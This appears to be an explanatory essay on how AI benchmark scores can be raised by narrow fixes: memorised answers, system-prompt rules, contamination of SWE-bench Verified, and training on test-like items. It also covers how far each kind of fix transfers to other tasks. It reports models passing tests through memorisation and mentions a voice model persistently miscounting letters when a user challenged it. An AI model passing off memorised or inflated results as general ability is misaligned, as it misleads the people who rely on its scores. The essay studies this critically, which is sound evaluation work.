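# Benchmark-specific fixes, tool routing and general capability in AI systems

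## The question and the terms it needs

People compare AI systems mostly by testing them. A system can pass a test because it has become more capable, because its developers trained it on that kind of question, or because someone arranged for a special-purpose program to do the work. The score is the same in each case, but how much a buyer or researcher can infer from it about the system's other work depends on the explanation. Many arguments about AI progress are really about which explanation holds for a given result.

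### The parts of a system

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and repeats this until it has written an answer. It makes these predictions with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, which are set during training. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first learns from vast amounts of text to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers then usually train it further on chosen tasks and on examples of good answers. The numbers stay fixed after training, so a user who corrects a chatbot's mistake in conversation does not change the model.

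Much can still change around a fixed model. The company that runs a chatbot usually puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. It contains instructions and facts such as the current date. The company can also have the model reason step by step, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the written steps serve as scratch paper. Halimeh and colleagues note that in current models the amount of reasoning is a setting that ranges from none to high.

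A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or an interpreter that runs Python code. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to run the tool and return the result. The harness also supplies the model's inputs and tools, stores its memory and carries out its other actions. "The system" means the model, the harness and the tools together.

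A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The score is useful mainly as evidence of how well a system would do on similar tasks outside the set. For example, a system that solves most of a set of 500 school mathematics problems can presumably solve other school mathematics problems too. This inference holds only if the system got its answers in a way that would also work on those other problems.

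### Why a model does not see the letters

In 2024, the question "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became the internet's stock example of a silly AI mistake, because models often missed that there are three. Most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half of the time, according to *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026).

The usual explanation starts with the tokeniser, a separate program that processes text before it reaches the model. It cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in the list. *The Life of a Token* (2026) reports that vocabularies commonly contain from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, uses the strawberry question to introduce byte-pair encoding, the standard method for building such a vocabulary. The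 method starts with single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one or two tokens and rare words as many.

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens, *str*, *aw* and *berry*. Each token reaches the model as a number, and the number for *berry* does not indicate that the token has two r's. The later GPT-4o receives the whole word, with the space before it, as the single number 101830.

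The model can still have information about the spelling. A person who hears "strawberry" spoken aloud doesn't see any letters either, but can count them from knowing how to spell the word. A model picks up spelling indirectly, from text in which people spell words out, misspell them, capitalize them or split them up in computer code. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 open models for this information by training a simple classifier to read properties of a word from the model's internal numbers. They placed the word in a sentence that contained no question about spelling. In every model, the classifier recovered the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter better than the control predictors did. About 70% of that signal was already in the list of numbers that represents each token, before the model had processed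 the sentence. Word length, however, became readable only at the point where the model had to answer a question about it, so the model has to work out some facts about a word's letters when asked.

A model has to learn the stored part many times, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket changes the tokens. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across common variants of "strawberry", and 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. Models also split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another.

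All this makes counting harder. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models for the length of English words without step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 97.7% on words of one token to 46.2% on words of six or more, though words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so tokenisation may not explain the whole drop. Yank-Jacobs doubts the tokenisation explanation altogether, arguing that "strawberry" is so common that its tokens must be familiar however the tokeniser splits it. But a model can be familiar with how a token is used in sentences and still have learned little about its letters, since people seldom spell out common words. A better reason for doubt is that some models count letters well despite tokenisation.

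### Five ways to arrive at three

The easiest way for a model to get the strawberry question right is to memorise the answer. By 2025 the question and its answer were widespread online, and so very probably in the training data. This is called contamination, which means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the data a model learned from. Such a model can recall "three" without counting. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user gave several Gemini 2.0 models the word with an extra r, which makes four, and they answered three. One of them repeated the word in its normal spelling, so it may have treated the extra letter as a typing error. Even so, it did not count the letters in the question. Rabe and colleagues go further and present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers explicitly trained recent models on the question.

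A company can also write a rule into the system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a public page of the prompts used in its Claude apps, includes such a rule for Claude Sonnet 3.7. When asked to count words, letters or characters, the model is to count explicitly "by assigning a number to each" before it answers. *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), a blog post, calls such lines hot fixes for well-known "gotchas". The rule triggers a procedure that the model could already carry out, without teaching it anything new. It works only where the prompt is present, and Anthropic notes that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, through which programmers reach the model directly. The prompts for Claude 4 and later models omit the rule.

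Training on letter-counting items changes the model itself. Developers can produce millions of such items, since a one-line program can compute the right answer for any word and letter. The model may learn a general procedure from them, or something closer to a long table of which tokens contain which letters, and it is hard to tell which.

The model can also spell the word out and count. Once it has written s, t, r and so on, each letter is a separate token that it can read. Keeping the tally is a separate skill, and it can fail even when the spelling is right. In September 2026, a video circulated of ChatGPT's voice mode spelling "seventeen" correctly, letter by letter, but then persistently counting three e's instead of four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that an OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older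 model, which can delegate to stronger models but hadn't in this case.

Finally, the model can write a line of Python that counts the r's in the word. The harness runs the line, and the model reports the result. ChatGPT could do this by August 2024, but the user had to ask for it, as the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) complains. The user therefore had to know already that the model would fail without help.

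All five give "three" for "strawberry". They should come apart on other inputs:

| How the system gets its answer | "blueberry" (how many b's?) | A random string of letters | A 300-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | No help, and may pull the answer towards three | No help | No help |
| Rule in the system prompt | Right, if the model follows the rule | Right, if the model follows the rule | An estimate, or a long count with slips |
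| Training on counting items | Probably right | Right only if the model learned a procedure | Probably wrong, unless the training included long texts |
| Spelling out and counting | Right, with occasional slips | Right, with occasional slips | Usually off by some amount |
| Python program | Right | Right | Right, if the whole text reaches the program intact |

Random strings are easier for models than they look, because tokenisers have no long chunks for them and split them into smaller pieces. In tests by Larni and colleagues, random strings had about 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words. They are still a good way to check whether a model has memorised answers, because nobody has published the answers for them.

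Long texts are hard because every letter is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model makes a mistake on one letter in a thousand, independently each time. It gets through the ten letters of "strawberry" with no mistakes 99% of the time. A 300-word text has roughly 1,500 letters, so the chance of no mistakes is 0.999^1500, or about 22%. To account for this, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the model tell the user that it could only approximate for large texts, unless it copied out every item. Models that skip the copying can be far off. In December 2024, Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* reported that xAI's Grok found 4 h's, rather than 27, in the opening sentence of the American Declaration of Independence.

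### Blueberries, and the models of 2026

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT users found that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's, when it has two. The data scientist Max Woolf then tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI. He sent each model just the question through an API, many times, because a model's answer can vary from one run to the next. On "strawberry", with 100 runs per model, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. On "blueberry", with 274 runs per model, most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat was wrong so often that Woolf checked its raw answers for a fault in the test. He found none.

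Perfect scores on "strawberry" and poor ones on "blueberry" are what one would expect from a memorised answer, and Woolf suspected that the companies had put the strawberry question into their training data. The test also refutes the popular excuse that GPT-5 failed because tokens prevent language models from counting letters, since the models that succeeded use tokens too. The sociologist Kieran Healy had also given GPT-5 "blueberry" in formats that break it into single letters, and it still answered three. Woolf's scores don't show how the successful models got the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out all nine letters and checked each one. Another model that answered only "two" could have relied on training in counting items or on a stored fact about the word "blueberry".

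By 2026 the leading models count the r's in "strawberry" correctly but sometimes miscount them in the names of other fruits. On April 28 ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". One user promptly got the answer "one" for "cranberry", which has three, and a journalist who tried GPT-5.5 got "two", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026). GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three for "strawberry" in a poll by the AI company Opper (*How many r are in strawberry?*). In a larger Opper poll (*How many r's in Strawberry?*), three of eleven models answered two, including Llama 4 Scout, which had just spelled the word correctly.

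Most of this is weak evidence, because these are single replies and people post the failures. More systematic tests exist for open models, and in those tests size seems to matter a lot. Small models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), while the larger ones that Larni and colleagues tested mostly passed 90% on simple questions about short strings. But the best of these larger models scored only 6.75% when asked to extract the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026 at full reasoning effort or with access to Python, where they would probably make the fewest errors.

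### Two things one might want to know

Someone who asks whether a chatbot can count letters may want to know whether the system reliably gives the right number when given a word and a letter. A system that calls Python every time does. A puzzle-setter who needs letter counts has no reason to care how the system gets them.

Or the person may want to know what the success implies about other tasks, which depends heavily on how the system got its answer. A memorised "three" is no evidence that the system can answer the same question about blueberries. A Python call suggests that the system can handle other questions that a short program can settle, but is little evidence of whether the model could keep a tally by itself. A model that has learned to spell and tally might also do better at anagrams, or at spotting a wrong digit in an account number, but someone would have to check. Transfer is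 the gain that a change brings on tasks it was not aimed at. A benchmark-specific fix is a change that raises the score on one benchmark or item type and does little for other tasks. Repeating the strawberry question cannot show which kind of change a developer has made.

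## Kinds of benchmark-specific fix and how far each one transfers

A company can try to improve its model's score on a letter-counting benchmark by planting a single answer, by making the model better at careful step-by-step work of every kind, or in many ways between these two. The table lists five fixes, starting with the one that should help with the fewest tasks.

| Fix | Letter-counting example | Tasks it should help with |
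|---|---|---|
| One memorised item | The model learns that "strawberry" has three r's | That question |
| A rule in the prompt | "Number each letter before you answer" | Whatever the rule names, wherever the prompt is present |
| Training on items in the benchmark's format | Thousands of questions of the form "How many x's are in y?" | New questions of that form |
| Training on synthetic lookalikes of the whole domain | Machine-made questions about counting, finding, swapping and reversing letters | Most tasks about spelling |
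| Training on the underlying skill | Practice at following long procedures without losing one's place | Spelling, arithmetic, bookkeeping, programming |

The order is approximate. For instance, a prompt rule about counting applies to every English word, while training on counting questions may teach a model little beyond the words in those questions.

The difference between a benchmark-specific fix and a general improvement is one of degree, and depends on how much of the gain transfers to other tasks. If a change raises the score on one benchmark by 20 points and scores on related tasks by 15, few people would call it benchmark-specific. Most would if the related scores rose by only one point. Scores on related tasks can also fall, in which case the developer has traded performance on those tasks for a higher benchmark score.

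How far a fix transfers also depends on which other tasks are considered. Training on English letter counts might transfer fully to German words, partly to counting the words in a sentence, and not at all to chess. Calling a fix "benchmark-specific" therefore means little unless one names the tasks it doesn't help with.

### Memorised answers and the end of SWE-bench Verified

A memorised answer transfers least of all, but memorised answers can still distort a major benchmark, even when nobody intends it. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the fix or feature was added, and has to write the change itself. Hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI assembled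 the set in 2024, after 1,699 candidate problems had each been reviewed by three experts.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. One reason was that many of the tests were faulty, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

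The other reason was contamination. The projects and their repairs are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and all three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of a problem from Django, a web framework, wrote out the repair with the correct line numbers.

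The two faults make each other worse. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Without information about their unstated requirements, a model would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, memorization of the original repair is one of the few ways left to gain points. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Knowledge of Django's history is useful in programming, but it doesn't help with a repair that nobody has written yet.

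None of this shows that any company deliberately trained on the test, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many points the models gained from memorization. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible competitive motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model, and anyone can check whether a model reproduces a published repair.

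OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken. The company withdrew its recommendation on July 8, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. A model that scores 80.3% fails fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes. Others have unstated requirements, which the model must have guessed or already known.

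### Rules in the prompt

A prompt rule is quick to write and reaches every user of an app at once, so it works well as a stopgap. The prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Sonnet 3.5 in July and September 2024 contain nothing about counting letters. The next version adds rules for counting letters and for familiar puzzles. When a user presents such a puzzle, the model is supposed to write out the puzzle's constraints and quote the user's message in support of each one. The stated reason is that Claude can "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles". For example, if someone asks how a farmer can cross a river with only a goat, a model trained on hundreds of versions with a wolf and a cabbage may solve the familiar puzzle instead. A later wording, quoted in Willison (2025), tells the model to copy every premise word for word to check whether the puzzle is "a new variant".

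Both rules cover far more than the questions people were posting online, but they still have gaps. Restating the premises is useful for almost any problem, yet the rule requires it only when the model treats the problem as a classic. Similarly, a request for a seven-letter word with two l's requires counting but doesn't include the word "count", so the model may not apply the counting rule.

The prompts don't include figures on how much the rules helped. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) provides indirect evidence from attempts to improve letter counting by changing the prompt. Xu and Ma tried four rewordings of their own and a fifth written by an Anthropic tool, but none solved the problem. Having the models reason before answering helped all of them a great deal, and raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82.4% to nearly 100%. So a rule that makes the model number each letter should work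 well, provided it can already spell the word.

Anthropic seems to have treated its rules as temporary. Breunig found in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) that Anthropic had dropped the counting rule and the other stopgaps from the prompt for Claude 4, and that the new model still answered the strawberry question correctly. Breunig's conclusion that Anthropic had "almost certainly" moved the fix into training is plausible, but the model would also have passed if it had only memorised the answer.

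The Claude 4 prompt also contained a new stopgap, a rule against opening a reply with praise for the user's question. Breunig traces the rule to the public embarrassment over a flattering version of GPT-4o about a month earlier, which he says came too late for Anthropic to train against the habit. If Breunig is right, a fix can start as a prompt rule and become a training fix in the next model, and how far it transfers may change when it does.

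### Training on one kind of question

Training a model on one kind of letter question can leave it worse at others. Xu and Ma drew 500 English words at random and asked four kinds of question about them: how often a given letter occurs, whether a given string of letters occurs in the word, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has. They then took Llama 3, an open model from Meta, trained it further on one kind of question at a time, and tested it on all four. The training answers included worked reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers:

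| Extra training on | Letter count | String in word | Word length | Different letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.6 | 58.2 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Letter count | 70.4 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| String in word | 30.6 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 31.4 |
| Word length | 28.2 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| Different letters | 45.0 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Practice at counting a given letter doubled the score on that task, a gain of almost 36 points, but the other three scores fell by an average of 12 points. The only sizeable gain on an untrained task was about 10 points in letter counting after practice at counting the distinct letters in a word, perhaps because both tasks involve noticing when a letter repeats. But the same training cut the word-length score almost in half and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, from 78.9% to 72.9%.

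Xu and Ma trained on a single task, which a company would be unlikely to do with a product. Mixing the counting questions with other material should limit the losses, but it may not produce much transfer. A model that had learned to spell words out and inspect the letters should have improved on all four tasks, and Llama 3 did not.

Even without such deliberate training, models can be much better at one letter task than at similar ones. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) is a benchmark built from 175,000 strings of four to ten letters. Two of its tasks involve counting, and the other two involve finding the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. GPT-4o-mini counted a given letter correctly 82.5% of the time, but found the last occurrence only 27.1% of the time. The best of the seven models, GPT-4o, scored 89.5% and 63.1% on the same tasks. All of these models are old by now, but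 the gap between the tasks suggests that being able to count letters doesn't mean a model knows how words are spelled.

A high counting score may not reflect counting. In Uzan and Pinter's results, Mistral-7B scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, on counting a given letter (71.7% to 61.9%), but lower on the other three tasks. Mistral's answers were right mostly when the true count was low. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that tends to answer "one" would get many of these questions right.

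### Unseen questions of a familiar kind

Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they are supposed to use only for testing. If a model does well on test questions it hasn't seen, people usually take this as evidence that it has learned something general.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined this assumption by training one copy of a model on the training split and deliberately training another on the test split, then giving both copies the test. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. If the test questions required anything that the model could not learn from the training questions, the copy trained on the test split should have scored much higher.

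It came out barely ahead, if at all. On GSM8K, a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) went from 88.4% to 91.7% after training on the training split, and to 91.9% after training on the test split. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it went from 68.8% to 74.0% either way. Chen and colleagues express the difference as a share of the cheating copy's score:

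$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{score after training on test} - \text{score after training on training split}}{\text{score after training on test}}$$

In the main experiment, with two sizes of Qwen2.5 and four benchmarks, the gap never exceeded about 1%. It was similarly small with another training method, with Llama 3, and on medical and logical questions.

Testing a model on unseen questions rules out memorised answers, but the questions may still be of a familiar kind. When the training and test splits come from the same source, a good test score can't show whether the model has learned mathematics or only the sort of mathematics the benchmark contains. The same is true of a held-out set, whose items developers never see, if those items closely resemble the public ones.

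Chen and colleagues attribute the vanishing gap to redundancy, meaning that the test questions largely repeat what a model already learns from the training questions. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the test questions evidently contain things a model can learn only from seeing them. Chen and colleagues also ran the comparison with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate written answers. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 42.0% on MATH after training on worked solutions from the training split and 64.2% after training on the test split.

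Reinforcement learning may be a poor way to memorise, because the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. If so, the small gap is partly good news, because practising on the test did not inflate the score much. The supervised comparison is shaky because both of its scores are below the 68.8% that the model achieved before any extra training, so the training seems to have made the model worse.

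### When practice reveals an ability

The biggest gains in this experiment came on HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams, and they suggest that practising for a test can help a model use knowledge it already has. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 52.2% to 75.2%, and training on just a tenth of the training questions raised it to 72.9%. So little practice, with no feedback except right or wrong, can hardly have taught the model much medicine. It presumably knew the medicine already and learned how to handle the questions, perhaps by reasoning before it chose an option or by giving its answer in the form the grading program expected.

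The scores after training also look like a better guide to which model has more medical knowledge. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 55.0%. After both were trained on the full training split, the larger model led by 75.2% to 67.2%.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt distinguish training on the test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which means practising the kind of question the test contains. This practice breaks no rule, but some developers do much more of it than others. Newer models of the time scored higher on popular benchmarks than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. When the researchers gave all the models the same practice before testing them, most of that advantage disappeared.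 They recommend doing this routinely so that differences in preparation don't distort comparisons between models.

The result supports both sides of the argument. The older models had more ability than their scores showed, so practice does reveal real ability. But the rising scores had exaggerated progress, because the newer models' lead had come largely from practice.

This defence holds only where practice reveals an ability that the model already has, and in the experiment on Llama 3 it seems to have done something else. If training on letter counts had only uncovered the model's knowledge of spelling, its answers to other questions about the same words should not have become worse. Which score to use also depends on what the model is for. Someone choosing a model for medical multiple-choice questions can reasonably go by its score after practice, but the score without practice is more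 informative for someone who will ask it odd questions in forms that nobody has anticipated.

### Training on a whole domain

A developer can try to improve a model across a whole domain rather than on one type of question, usually by training it on large numbers of similar problems generated by a program or another model. Some developers have done this for the abstract puzzles in the ARC benchmarks. Whether it works depends on how far the gains extend beyond the problems in the training set.

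Chen and colleagues measured how the gains from training vary with the similarity between training and test problems. They collected 44,785 problems and represented the meaning of each as a list of numbers, which let them calculate how similar any two were. They trained Qwen models on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the one before. Compared with its scores before this training, the larger model gained 7.25, 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25 points on the first four sets and lost 2.5 points on the most distant. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75.

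Chen and colleagues emphasize the losses at the far end, but 2.5 points on a set of 80 problems is only two problems, which could easily be chance. The steady decline is more convincing because it appears in both models. It also shows what "benchmark-specific" means in practice. Each fix has a curve like this, and a fix is more specific if its gain disappears sooner.

The same team rewrote problems from MATH so that each one stated a false rule and asked the model to apply it. One problem defined average speed as time divided by distance. The larger model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones, and in the published examples it ignored the new rule and used the familiar one. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models recite what they know instead of reasoning. But they don't report how the models scored on these problems before the extra training, so we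 can't tell whether that training caused the drop.

Lookalike problems can also be less varied than the domain they are meant to cover. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmark Shadows* that this lack of variety changes how a model develops. They define a benchmark shadow as a large apparent gain in capability on the targeted tests without a proportional improvement elsewhere. This can happen even if the model has never seen a test item, when its training data lean heavily towards the patterns that the tests reward.

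To study the mechanism, Zou and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on the same amount of text. One model saw varied data throughout. Another saw only a tenth of the usual examples, each repeated ten times, for the first half of its training. A third spent that half on examples in which a larger model had replaced unusual words and structures with common ones. Both then switched to the varied data. The researchers judged each model by the share of its weight matrices, which hold the numbers that training adjusts, for which a statistic fell within a range that earlier research associates with healthy training. The final share was 78.6% for varied data, 81.3% for repeated data and 77.2% for simplified data. They conclude that a model can recover from repetition, but that a loss of variety leaves lasting traces.

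A difference of 1.4 points is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a further run that changed only the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the weights, the figure was 61.2%. The statistic also describes the weights rather than what the model can do, and the narrow data were stand-ins that did not imitate any benchmark. A loss of variety may well do more harm than repetition, but these runs give only slight support for that idea.

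Zou and colleagues also compare real models of similar size that work with images. AndesVL-4B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-4B at answering questions about documents (96.0 vs. 95.3) but far lower on a benchmark of visual mathematics problems (27.1 vs. 51.6). One would expect this pattern if the developers of AndesVL had concentrated on documents and charts. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and Zou and colleagues call the evidence correlational.

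### Training on the underlying skill

Improving the skill behind a task should transfer best, but it isn't always clear what that skill is. People who are good at mathematics or programming can count letters, but when Xu and Ma tested several models with extra training in these subjects, the mathematical models showed no clear advantage over general-purpose ones. The programming models could write Python code that solved the counting tasks perfectly when the prompt asked for code, but they gave wrong answers when it simply asked the question. Evidently they could write a counting program without being able to carry out its steps themselves.

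If tokens were the real obstacle, splitting words differently would be an unusually broad fix, because it should improve every task that involves letters. Xu and Ma also tested this by giving the models each word as single letters, and found no improvement. Uzan and Pinter object to such experiments because they give the model input unlike anything in its training. In their own data, which they left unaltered, the number of tokens in a word was almost unrelated to whether a model counted its letters correctly, but models had more trouble locating a letter inside a long token. A new tokeniser might therefore help models find letters but do little to help them count letters.

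Keeping a tally is another candidate for the underlying skill. In May 2026 Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested it without requiring any spelling. They gave 126 versions of language models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number. The test began with 16 rows of about 32 items. If the average error was under 5%, the rows became longer. Otherwise, the test narrowed in on the length at which the model failed. Dai and Fan call the greatest length a model counts reliably its Stable Counting Capacity.

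Every model could count accurately only up to a limit, which was far below the amount of text it could accept. Most errors appeared abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted exactly up to a certain length and then began to answer with round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far off. Changing the letter or the way the items were separated shifted the limit for several models. A model that had learned to count in the abstract would count a's and x's equally well, so this ability too is partly tied to the form of the question. Versions that reason before they answer used several times as many tokens, with little or no improvement.

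Dai and Fan conclude from these results that language models cannot reliably follow even simple rules. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because the models had to answer with only a number and so could not number the items in their reply, which Claude's old prompt rule told it to do. Most people would also lose their place in a row of a thousand a's if they couldn't mark them off. The test also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

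It is also unclear whether better counting would help with much else. Dai and Fan found only weak to moderate correlations between counting capacity and scores on science questions and programming problems. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, nearly all models from before the benchmark's release did badly, whatever their counting capacity. Among models trained after the release, scores correlated strongly with counting capacity. Dai and Fan suspect that the newer models are familiar with the puzzle format, so their scores now depend on how well they keep track of intermediate steps. That would fit the argument of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that a test measures ability better once all the models have practised for it. But newer models tend to be better at most things, and two abilities that improve over the same years will correlate even if neither contributes to the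 other.

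## What the repair of a published failure shows

Outsiders rarely learn which kind of fix a company has made. They see only that one model got a critic's published question wrong and the next model gets it right. Since 2020, much of the argument over such fixes has been about simple problems that defeat language models, collected by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

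### Two readings of a right answer

One reading treats the right answer as progress:

1. The old model failed because it was too weak at that kind of reasoning.
2. The new model gets the question right.
3. Nobody prepared the new model for that particular question.
4. So the new model reasons better, and will do better on other questions of the same kind.
5. This has happened to one list of failures after another, so it will probably happen to the next.

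The sceptical reading starts from the same facts:

1. The question was a sample from a huge class, and the failure showed that the model lacks something people use for the whole class, such as a sense of how objects behave.
2. Once the question is public, a company can train on it, so it is no longer a fair sample.
3. A right answer to it therefore reveals little about the rest of the class.
4. New questions from the class still defeat the new model.
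5. So the model still lacks whatever it lacked before.

The two sides disagree about how the model does on new questions, which outsiders can check, and about whether anyone prepared it, which they seldom can. The sceptical argument also has a gap near the end, because a model that still fails some new questions may have improved, for example from failing half of them to failing a tenth.

### Alexander's count

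The blogger Scott Alexander made the case for progress in *My Bet* (2022). He took nine prompts from a January 2020 essay by Marcus, all of which OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed, and gave them word for word to a recent version of GPT-3. For example, GPT-2 had completed a sentence about growing up on Mykonos with "Creole" as the speaker's fluent language, while GPT-3 wrote "Greek". By his count, GPT-3 got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly the answers were judged.

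Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and Davis. In one of them, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The original model had suggested sawing the door in half, while the newer version suggested taking the legs off the table. Alexander scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six overall. He concluded that if people have some kind of intelligence that these models lack, none of Marcus's examples had identified it, since the failures tended to disappear within a year or two.

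Alexander also tried a similar example alongside each prompt, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's own examples by hand, and reported that it hadn't. These variants were the most informative part of his experiment, but he gave no scores for them.

### Rerunning the whole list

Marcus replied a day later in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right. But he saw no sign that they had acquired a model of the world, and said that he and Davis could still easily make them fail in every category from their article, including physical, social and biological reasoning.

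Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran nearly all of their 2020 questions, including those that GPT-3 had originally got right:

| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Some of GPT-3's answers got worse between 2020 and 2022. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022. Davis and Marcus accused Alexander of "tipping the scales", because retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration.

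They were right about the bias, and it is worse because GPT-3 chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time. A critic asks each question once and publishes the 50 or so failures. Anyone who then puts those 50 questions to the unchanged model will see about 25 apparent repairs. Something like this happened with a prompt about grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice. Alexander got a good answer in 2022, while Davis and Marcus got one they graded as flawed.

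Still, the rerun can't show that GPT-3 had barely improved. If one treats the two rounds as independent samples, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a gain of 18. The grading was also strict. One answer sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a soup spoon, but failed because it added that one could ask for a fork if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus themselves noted that bizarre answers had become much rarer, a real change that their three-grade scale hardly reflects.

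The claim that new failures are easy to find is also subject to selection bias. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis published a new set of wrong answers from May and June of that year. He described them as somewhat cherry-picked, though not drastically, and mentioned leaving out about ten right answers to variants of one story. This disclosure is useful because a critic who searches long enough will find failures in almost any model. A model that gets 90% of such questions right has an 88% chance of missing at least one of twenty. Readers need to know how many questions the critic tried before they can tell whether the model is bad or the critic was persistent.

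### The suspicion of hand-fixing

A more serious charge is that companies just correct the published answers. In January 2022 the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory replies. When he asked twice more in March, it advised against it both times. He then tried new questions and saw poor answers improve overnight. Asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 said one day that it depended on the situation and the next day that one should use a match. Smith knew that OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to help train the model, and concluded that they were rewriting its bad answers.

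*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, at first presented this story as true and later carried a correction. The contractors had produced examples for a round of training. OpenAI told a reporter that it did not hire people to edit answers, and Smith said he had been mistaken. A reader of the post had asked GPT-3 the campfire question several times in a row and got different answers, including one that recommended either the match or the bat.

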